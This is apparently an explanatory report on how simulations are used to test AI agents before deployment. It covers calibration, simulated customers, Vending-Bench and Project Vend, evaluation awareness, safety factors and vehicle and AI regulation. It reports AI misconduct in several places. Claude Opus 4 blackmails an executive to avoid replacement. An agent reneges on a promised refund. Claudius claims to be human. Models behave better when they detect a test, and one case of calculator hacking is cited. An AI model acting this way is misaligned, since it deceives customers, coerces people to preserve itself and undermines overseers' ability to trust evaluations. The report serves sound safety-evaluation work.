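One team assumes that waiting annoys people, so its model adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a complaint for each minute of waiting. The other team assumes that difficult problems annoy people no matter how long they wait, so its model sets the chance at 4 percent for easy cases and 20 percent for hard ones. Both models reproduce the company's records exactly.

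| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints on record | 4% | 20% | 12% |
| Waiting model, with the assistant | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Difficulty model, with the assistant | 4% | 20% | 12% |

Modellers call this equifinality, meaning that different mechanisms can lead to the same observed outcome. Ten more years of records wouldn't help the company choose between the two models, because hard cases have always waited longer. A small experiment would help, such as answering 100 randomly chosen hard cases in 2 minutes each. The waiting model predicts about 4 complaints from those cases, and the difficulty model predicts about 20.

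The German petrol stations described earlier raise the same problem. Learned punishment, price-matching rules and a shared software supplier could each explain the higher margins, but banning stations from sharing a supplier would lower prices only if the sharing caused those margins. As Larooij and Törnberg point out, a simulation that reproduces a pattern shows that an explanation is sufficient, but not that it is necessary.

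### Why more detail is harder to calibrate

Waiting and difficulty probably both matter, so a modeller could reasonably include both. Let the percentage of customers who complain be c + a × (minutes waited), plus b if the case is hard. The records give two equations, c + 2a = 4 and c + 10a + b = 20, for three unknowns. Any value of a between 0 and 2 fits the records exactly, so the forecast with the assistant, 12 − 4a, can be anything from 4 to 12 percent.

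The combined model is more realistic than either simple one, but it can't narrow down the forecast. Reporting the whole range is useful because it shows readers how uncertain the forecast is. If the modeller picks one good fit and reports only 7 percent, that figure is still a guess, though the extra realism makes it look better founded.

Real simulations contain many more unknowns. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute warn that as a simulation grows more complex, it may look more like a realistic system in general while becoming harder to calibrate to a particular deployment. Using a language model to play the customers makes this worse. A simulated customer who types an angry message after ten minutes is more convincing than a line of code that adds 2 percent a minute. But how often such customers get angry is still an assumption, and nobody can read or adjust it directly because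 it is now encoded in the model's billions of parameters.

### Which way simplifications push the result

Reid and colleagues list five simplifications that make testing feasible but can hide failures. The last column of the table shows whether each would usually raise or lower the measured failure rate, judging by how the hidden failures arise.

| Simplification | What it can hide | Measured failure rate |
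|---|---|---|
| Testing one agent at a time | Copies that fail together | Too low |
| Offering few tools | Wrong choices among many tools | Usually too low |
| Running for a short time | Agents adapting to one another's strategies | Usually too low |
| Supplying tidy, structured inputs | Misreading of messy real information | Too low |
| Using game-like settings | How the agent acts when the choices are realistic | Either |

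There are exceptions. A missing tool can also create failures, as when the laboratory agent reset its whole email setup because it had no tool for deleting one message. A short run can look worse than a long deployment if staff gradually learn which of the agent's answers to check. Toy settings can overstate or understate a risk because a game's rules may reward greed more or less than a real purchasing department does.

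Most of these errors bias the result in the same direction, so they are more likely to add up than to cancel out. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which is larger when testers trust the simulation less. This is better than taking the rate at face value, but choosing the factor takes judgement. OpenAI's replay underestimated calculator hacking 21-fold, so even a factor of ten would have been too small. Multiplying a rate of zero also still gives zero, so after 3,000 runs without a failure, testers should apply the factor to the upper bound of 1 in 1,000, which a factor of ten would raise to 1 in 100.

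### Simulated people

Many deployment simulations need simulated customers, patients or voters, and researchers have tested how well language models can play them. The best-known study is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions, for roughly two hours each. The researchers then gave a language model each person's transcript and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would. They have since repeated the analysis with a recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added simulations based on people's answers to other survey questions.

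| Basis for the answers | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Participants repeated their own answers only 79.5 percent of the time, so that is a more reasonable target than 100 percent. The study's early version became known for a figure of 85 percent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is normalised, meaning that the agents' accuracy was divided by the participants' own consistency. Normalising makes results sound better than they are. On the new data, giving everyone the most common answer, without simulating anybody, would score 75 percent (59.3 / 79.5).

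Together, the interviews and other survey answers still closed about two thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency. But they did not help predict choices that involved real money. In five economic games, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, simulations based on interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting the sample's average for everyone. Simulating how customers will respond to refunds or prices is closer to predicting behavior in the games than answers to the opinion survey.

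A second project, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), built simulated copies of 2,058 Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions. It calls the copies digital twins, although they are not updated with new data. On questions held back for testing, the twins' answers were 71.7 percent accurate, compared with 81.7 percent for the people themselves when they answered again and 59.2 percent for random guessing.

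The twins did much worse in a later test on new material. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, and gave their twins the same questions. They measured accuracy by how close each answer came on the response scale. Full twins, which had hundreds of extra answers from each person, scored 0.748, almost the same as the 0.746 for a model given only demographic details. A model told nothing about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The extra answers did help to rank people, but the average correlation between twins and humans was only about 0.20, compared with 0.145 for demographics alone.

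The two research groups partly disagree about why. Peng and colleagues think the twins default to stereotypes and the language model's own tendencies. Park and colleagues repeated some of these tests and found that their best simulations agreed more often with the actual person than with a demographic stereotype. The newer model and the choice of questions may each explain some of the difference. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions still appeared in the transcripts, and about four in ten more could be inferred from them. A deployment puts people in situations they have never described to anyone, so the test with new material is probably the better guide.

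### Groups of simulated people

Many errors about individuals do not cancel out in a group. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. They calculate that surveying about ten real people would have estimated the human average roughly as well.

Simulations predict the direction of a difference between groups better than its size. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports getting the direction right in 84.3 percent of cases, compared with 76.8 percent for an ordinary statistical model based on demographics. When Park and colleagues repeated five experiments with simulated participants, the ranking of the effects was close to the order found with human participants, but the typical effect was 4.9 times too large, even with the richest data. A company could use such a simulation to choose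 which of two refund policies to try first, but not to forecast how much money either would save.

Some effects did not appear at all. *Twin-2K-500* asked about a vaccine that carried a 5 percent risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10 percent risk of death. About 45 percent of the people refused it, but only 4 percent of their digital twins did. Peng and colleagues also found that twins were too rational, and that they viewed technology unusually favourably. Simulated customers may therefore accept an AI assistant's sensible advice far more readily than real customers would.

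For rare failures, the most harmful error is that simulated people vary too little. The answers from Park and colleagues' demographic simulations had 70 percent of the human standard deviation, and those from their best simulations had 87 percent. Suppose customers' impatience follows a bell curve, and an agent breaks down only with customers more than three standard deviations above the average. About 1 in 740 real customers is that impatient. Even if a simulation got the average right, with 87 percent of the real spread only about 1 in 3,500 simulated customers would be that impatient, and the simulation would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of about 5. With 70 percent, it would be about 1 in 110,000, an underestimate by a factor of about 150.

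### Whether anyone checks

Larooij and Törnberg's *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* reviews 35 studies in which language models play people who interact, for example on a simulated social network. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking people or another language model whether the behaviour seemed believable. Most of the 35 studies drew their conclusions from a single run. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) still calls methods for validating such simulations "nascent".

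Even studies that compared their output with real data often compared the wrong thing. Researchers usually build a simulated social network to test how a change of algorithm would affect people, but many checked whether the simulated posts read like real ones. Unless the algorithm responds to writing style, that resemblance is weak evidence that users would react to one another as the simulation assumes.

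Larooij and Törnberg also see a use for ordinary simulations that are very simple and aren't meant to represent any particular place. These can show that a mechanism is able to produce a pattern. They doubt that language models suit this purpose, because nobody can explain why the models act as they do. This objection seems too strict for risk testing. If simulated agents find a way to pay a refund twice, engineers can reproduce and fix the fault without knowing why the model did it. The objection is much stronger when a company wants to know how many customers will do something.

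### A simulated vending machine and a real shop

Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, is one of the few organisations to have run the same kind of agent in both a simulated business and a real one. Its *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agents emailed suppliers, ordered stock and set prices, while a formula determined how much customers bought. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. In its worst run, the model finished with less than it started with.

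Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which Andon Labs and Anthropic had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, lost money. Staff talked it into selling goods at a loss, including tungsten cubes.

The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had better tools, a separate agent for making merchandise, and a third agent as its chief executive. According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), the business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as this phase went on, but new kinds of failure appeared.

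| Failure | In the simulation | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Losing touch with the facts | An agent took a routine daily fee for a crime and tried to report it to the FBI | Claudius claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer |
| Unproductive loops | Agents stopped selling and repeated themselves | Claudius and the chief executive exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" all night |
| Giving in to customers | Customers could not write to the agent | Claudius gave unwise discounts and free items |
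| Believing false claims | Nobody on the staff to make them | A worker persuaded Claudius that colleagues had voted for a name, and it announced a man called Mihir as chief executive |
| Breaking the law | No laws to break | The agents nearly agreed to an illegal contract for onions, and Claudius offered a guard less than the minimum wage |

The failures that occurred in both settings came mostly from the agent's own long message history, which the simulation reproduced well. Nearly all the others began when a person typed something that nobody could have typed in the simulation. The shop's staff did not need to be skilled attackers to find them. A version of Vending-Bench with customers who haggled might have exposed the discounts, but probably not the onion contract, which is illegal only because of a 1958 American law.

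Judging the chief executive agent by discounts alone would be misleading. Discounts fell by about 80 percent after it started, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable in spite of this agent, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared its blind spots.

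It is hard to tell what caused the improvement in the second phase, because the models, tools and instructions all changed. Anthropic says its staff had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Anthropic considers the requirement to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price one of the most effective changes, but it did not test that change alone.

Results from one real shop may not carry over to other real shops either. Anthropic's employees know a lot about language models and enjoyed trying to trick this one, so they probably manipulated it more than customers in an ordinary office would. To test it outside the company, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters run both versions in their newsroom, and the reporters also found ways to get goods for free.

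The shop's agents were too generous, but an agent in a later simulation was dishonest to save money. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, running a business in a newer version of Vending-Bench, promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Either the newer model or the harsher instructions could explain the difference. The agent might also have treated the simulation as a game in which nobody gets hurt.

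### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Unlike a missing tool or an unrealistic customer, it can undermine external validity even when the simulation copies the real setting perfectly, because the results won't carry over if the model recognizes the simulation and acts differently in it.

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5 percent of the cases it takes to be real and 0.5 percent of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80 percent of simulated cases as tests, its measured failure rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5, or 1.4 percent. In deployment, the rate would be close to 5 percent. Running more simulations would make the 1.4 percent estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the deployment rate.

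Testers can discard the runs in which the model writes that it suspects a test, but this only partly solves the problem. If the model mentions half of its suspicions, the remaining runs have a failure rate of 2 percent, still far below 5 percent. Comparisons between versions can also mislead. If a new version had the same two failure rates but recognised 90 percent of the simulated cases as tests, it would fail in 0.95 percent of them and look about a third safer than the old version.

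The gap can be larger than in this example. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and asked it to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. The researchers did not assign these conclusions at random, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. What a model writes about its situation may also differ from what drives its behaviour.

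For its system card on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic tested more directly whether recognising that a situation is artificial makes a model behave better. Its researchers suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with that recognition, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This supports the hypothesis, although the suppression may have disturbed the model in other ways.

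Models are also fairly good at recognising tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for human judges. By February 2026, this awareness had stopped at least one outside assessment. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model remarked on being tested so often that the evaluation company Apollo Research gave no formal verdict on its alignment. Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments.

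Simulated customers make this problem worse when they all write alike and never act irrationally, because a model can take that as a clue that it is being tested. Using real records removes many such clues. When OpenAI replayed ordinary chats, models suspected a test about as rarely as in real use. A business that doesn't exist yet has no records, so the remaining check is a limited trial with real customers. In 1,000 real cases, the agent in the example would misbehave about 50 times instead of the 14 forecast from the simulation, which is more than enough to expose the error. Reid and colleagues caution that people often supervise such trials more closely than the full deployment, which can hide failures again. A trial of 1,000 cases is also far too small to show a one-in-a-million failure.

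## How simulation results enter deployment decisions and rules

An organisation has to act on its simulation results before it runs a trial with real customers, which could expose a wrong forecast. It can fix a fault, set a limit, choose what to monitor, or delay the release. Each decision relies on the simulation being right about something different, as the hypothetical examples of the refund agent and the robotaxi desk show.

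| Decision | Example | What the simulation must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a fault | The refund agent checks the payment record before it pays, so a stalled database no longer causes double payments | That the fault can happen |
| Set a limit | No more than 300 robotaxis for 50 operators | How the system behaves under load |
| Choose what to monitor | An alert sounds when cars ask for help more often than every 25 minutes of driving | Which measurement changes before the failure |
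| Delay release | The refund agent waits until it fails in fewer than 1 percent of conversations | The real failure rate |

The limit of 300 comes from the bad day in the earlier example, when each car drives for five minutes and then needs an answer that takes an operator one minute. Each car sends a request every six minutes, so 300 cars send 50 a minute, which is as many as the operators can handle.

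Fixing a fault requires the least trust in the simulation. If engineers see the agent pay twice, they can change the code and rerun the same seeds to check the repair, even if the simulated customers are unrealistic. Trust matters most for release decisions, which depend on how often the agent will fail in real use.

A failure rate alone isn't enough to decide whether to release a system. In their 2025 report for the Gradient Institute, Reid and colleagues separate risk analysis (estimating how likely and how harmful a failure is) from risk evaluation (deciding whether to accept the risk). A rate of 0.2 percent might be acceptable for refunds under $20 but not for doses of medicine. Delaying a refund agent also does harm if the existing refund desk makes more mistakes than the agent would.

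### Four stages of testing

Reid and colleagues advise organisations to increase people's exposure to a new group of agents gradually:

1. **Simulation and probing.** Simplified scenarios give early clues about how the agents behave and interact.
2. **Sandboxed testing.** The agents work under realistic constraints but in full isolation.
3. **Pilot.** The agents serve a small number of real customers, with extra safety controls and more human supervision.
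4. **Full deployment with monitoring.** Staff watch for known failures and have ways to discover unknown ones, such as customer feedback.

Each stage tests the assumptions made in the previous one. If the refund agent fails in 0.2 percent of sandboxed conversations and 2 percent of real ones, the company should find out why the rates differ before it gives more customers access.

A small pilot can miss systemic failures. Twenty robotaxis will never create a queue for 50 operators. The company could assign one operator to the 20 cars to match the full fleet's ratio, but requests that coincide cause longer waits with one operator than with fifty, so the pilot would overstate waiting times on ordinary days. To learn how the full fleet behaves, the company has to combine the pilot's measurements with a simulation, or expand in steps and monitor the waiting time at each one.

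### Planning for five times the simulated rate

Suppose the refund agent fails in 20 of 10,000 simulated conversations, or 0.2 percent. With the Gradient Institute's safety factor set at 5, the company plans for a real failure rate of 1 percent. If it expects 20,000 conversations a month and each mistake takes 15 minutes to correct, it sets aside 50 hours of staff time a month instead of 10.

Reid and colleagues don't suggest any values for the factor, and the best basis for choosing one is the company's own record. Suppose the company has released four earlier agents, whose real failure rates were 1.5, 2, 3 and 4.5 times the simulated rates. A factor of 5 would have covered all four. But if the new agent resembles the earlier ones, its ratio is equally likely to rank anywhere among the five, so it has a 1 in 5 chance of being the highest. The company would need 19 earlier releases to reduce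 that chance to 1 in 20.

A single factor is also too crude for a system that can fail in several ways, because a simulation may estimate the rate of one failure accurately and greatly underestimate another, as OpenAI's forecast did with calculator hacking. Part of the factor also has to cover chance variation, since 20 failures in 10,000 runs are compatible with a simulated rate of up to about 0.31 percent, and 1 percent is only 3.2 times that.

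A pilot replaces some of this guesswork with data. The table shows three possible pilot results and the range of real failure rates compatible with each at 95 percent confidence.

| Pilot result | Real failure rate | Multiple of the simulated 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 failures in 1,000 conversations | 0.2–1.3% | 1.1–6.5 |
| 30 failures in 5,000 conversations | 0.4–0.9% | 2.0–4.3 |
| 15 failures in 1,000 conversations | 0.8–2.5% | 4.2–12 |

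Six failures in 1,000 conversations suggest a factor of 3 but don't rule out 6, so the company should keep planning for 1 percent. Thirty failures in 5,000 also suggest a factor of 3, but would justify lowering the plan to 0.9 percent. If 15 of the first 1,000 conversations fail, the simulation has probably left something out, and someone should read those 15 to find it rather than just raise the factor to 8. In every case, the company should count the mistakes that supervisors caught in time, because the full deployment will have fewer supervisors.

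Multiplying a simulation result by a safety factor works badly for systems with a threshold. On an ordinary day at the robotaxi desk, about 20 of the 1,000 cars are stopped. A company that applied a safety factor of 5 would plan for 100. But if each car needed help five times as often, after every 10 minutes of driving instead of every 50, about 500 would be stopped. For anything that many agents share, the company should instead multiply the load in the simulation and run it again.

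### What the law asks of a simulator

The most specific rules on simulation concern vehicles. In the EU, a manufacturer needs official approval for each type of fully automated vehicle, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions. The manufacturer may use simulation as evidence, but it has to show that the simulator is credible. In the original 2022 wording, this depends on five properties:

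- capability, or what the simulator can do and what risks come with using it;
- accuracy, or how well it reproduces the data it is meant to match;
- correctness, or how sound its data and algorithms are;
- usability, or what training and experience its users need;
- fitness for purpose, or how well it suits the driving system and the conditions in which the vehicle will operate.

A simulator that passes the assessment can support an approval only within the "envelope" that the assessment defines. For example, a simulator that reproduces braking on dry roads might support claims about dry roads but not about ice. The manufacturer must also store every version of the simulator that produced data for certification, and explain why its staff are competent to validate and use it.

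The regulation defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. But it covers types of vehicle, and each track test it lists, such as a pedestrian crossing the lane or another car cutting in, involves only one automated vehicle. A fleet could still overwhelm its remote operators even if every car in it passed all the tests.

The United Nations has drafted similar rules for much of the world. Its forum for vehicle regulations approved them in June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, manufacturers must show that their simulations, track tests and road tests are credible. They must also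 submit a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk.

According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on tests with a fixed pass mark. This approach suits simulation, because simulation results rarely mean much without an argument for why they apply. It also leaves more to the assessor's judgement.

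Assessors can check the manufacturer's evidence with their own tests. According to a European Commission proposal of April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), these tests may be virtual if they stay within the simulator's capability. A virtual test on the manufacturer's own simulator could reveal a misreported result but not an error in the simulator itself. Under another proposal, from the engineering body SAE, assessors would request further evidence when they decide that more scenarios are needed. Both proposals concern guidance on the rules, and GlobalAutoRegs notes that the draft guidance introduces no new obligations.

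### Rules and principles for AI models and agents

The closest EU text for general-purpose AI is the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is for companies whose models are capable enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. The term depends on the scale of the harm, as in the Fraunhofer definition earlier, so a single model could pose a systemic risk without interacting with other systems.

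A company that follows the code first writes scenarios for each systemic risk it has identified. It then models how the risk could lead to harm and estimates the harm's probability and severity. It compares the estimate with acceptance criteria, leaving a safety margin to allow for the limits of its assessment. This margin serves the same purpose as the Gradient Institute's safety factor, and neither source gives a number for it.

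The estimate can be a number, a score or a description in words. The code lists simulations among several ways to test a model, so a company could follow it without simulating a deployment. This flexibility is reasonable for risks that nobody knows how to simulate, but it makes estimates hard to compare across companies.

Guidance on agents addresses interaction more directly. Casper and Mindermann (2026) wrote *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, two of which are relevant to simulation.

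Under the principle of validated deployment, the criteria for releasing an agent should reflect how independently it acts, how sensitive its field is and how much it can do. There should also be criteria for updating and withdrawing it. Developers build the test environments, the organisations that deploy the agents set the criteria, and outside evaluators check them in realistic settings that change as the agent acts.

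Under the principle of multi-agent stability, organisations should test for behaviour that emerges when agents interact, even if every agent has passed its own evaluation. They should also test across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure, which could reveal that 1,000 agents running on one model all fail together. Testing across deployments would often require competitors to cooperate, and Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that commercial sensitivities make this harder. Some measures don't need such cooperation, such as capping how many agents can run at once and limiting how far one failure can spread.

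These texts differ in legal force:

| Text | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU regulation on fully automated vehicles | Binding; amended since 2022 |
| UN Regulation on automated driving | Not yet in force |
| UN Global Technical Regulation on automated driving | Takes effect through each country's own rules |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but the AI Act's duties behind it are binding |
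| Singapore Consensus | Not binding; describes itself as "not a policy document" |

The two UN texts have similar content but belong to different treaties. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft UN Regulation to its treaty's member countries on 30 July. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. If it does, it still won't bind countries that have objected or given notice that they won't apply it yet. The other text, the Global Technical Regulation, is for countries such as the United States. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country decides through its own process whether to adopt all or part of that regulation.

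The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, even if they don't sign the code. Following the code is one way to show that they comply. The Act also regulates some pilots. Casper and Mindermann note that tests of high-risk AI systems under Article 60 require registration, the participants' consent and a plan for withdrawal. A company that moves such a system from a sandbox to tests with real people therefore gains new evidence but also takes on legal duties.

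### The Bank of England's two rounds

None of these texts provides for a regulator to simulate many companies' systems together. The Bank of England has done something close to this for financial markets. In its system-wide exploratory scenario, which ended in November 2024, it asked roughly 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms how they would respond to a sudden market shock. The Bank wanted to learn how their responses would combine, not to pass or fail individual firms.

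An invented example shows why the exercise needed two rounds. Suppose ten funds each plan to borrow £2 billion from banks during a shock, while the banks plan to lend £12 billion in total. Each plan looks sensible alone, but together the funds are £8 billion short. In the second round, the regulator tells the funds about the shortfall, and they decide to sell bonds instead. The sales push down prices, and other firms that hold the same bonds now need cash too.

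In the Bank's exercise, for example, some funds expected to raise cash through repo, a form of short-term borrowing secured on bonds, but banks were not willing to lend as much as the funds wanted. The Bank added the firms' first responses to a revised scenario and asked them what they would do now. It concluded that their combined actions could amplify a shock, particularly in the market for sterling corporate bonds. No firm could have found this by testing itself, because each knew only its own plans.

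The firms described what they expected to do, but they might act differently in a panic, and their plans might have kept changing in a third or fourth round. AI trading agents would partly solve this problem, because a regulator could run the software instead of asking about it, and could repeat the rounds until behaviour settled. In a May 2024 speech, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, argued for testing advanced trading algorithms in multi-agent sandboxes.

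In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that widespread use of similar AI models could lead firms to take similar positions and react in the same way in a crisis. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests.

Whether anyone could run such an exercise outside finance depends on the tiers of governance that Reid and colleagues describe. A marketplace could require its sellers to submit their agents for a joint test, but nobody could require this of every agent on the open internet.

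### Simulation as a search for faults or as assurance

Few people object to using simulation to find faults. It is usually much cheaper than a real trial, nobody gets hurt, and engineers can repeat a failure until they understand it. More people object when an organisation presents the same runs as evidence that its system is safe.

Managers may use simulation results to justify a decision they have already made. Reid and colleagues ask what happens if a benchmark misses critical failures but an organisation uses its results to justify deployment. This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose a company builds five equally defensible models of its customers, and their estimates of the failure rate typically differ from the true rate of 1 percent by a factor of about two in either direction. If the company uses whichever model gives the lowest rate, it will typically report less than 0.5 percent,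 and it could sincerely believe that it chose the most realistic model.

The EU vehicle regulation would only partly prevent this, because manufacturers have to store only the simulator versions that produced certification data, and the four rejected models produced none. A better safeguard is to set the scenarios, before the first run, along with the safety factor and the result that would delay the release, and then to report all the runs. OpenAI partly did this when it publicly filed its GPT-5.4 forecasts.

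Reid and colleagues observe that the aims of red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, conflict with those of developers who need to deliver on time. They recommend that red teams either work independently or have incentives that reward genuine stress testing instead of "superficial box ticking". The same argument applies to the people who build a company's simulator, because they decide which actors and shared resources to leave out.

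Another worry is that the developer whose product is under review holds the best data. An outside auditor can use public conversations, but these produced less accurate forecasts than OpenAI's private ones. Developers can fairly reply that they know their product best and that handing over users' conversations would breach privacy. An auditor could instead choose the scenarios and graders while the developer runs them on its own machines. The auditor would see the results without receiving the data, but would have to trust or verify that the developer had run the right model.

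In the meantime, it makes sense to ask for more evidence when a developer reports a clean record than when it reports a serious fault in its own product. A fault report is usually credible because it is against the developer's interest and engineers can reproduce the fault. Evidence for a clean record could include results from scenarios chosen by someone else or earlier forecasts that turned out to be right. Official approval calls for similar caution. In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, Stefano Ammirati of the international motoring federation welcomes the UN vehicle rules but describes them as a beginning, not "the definitive validation of this technology".
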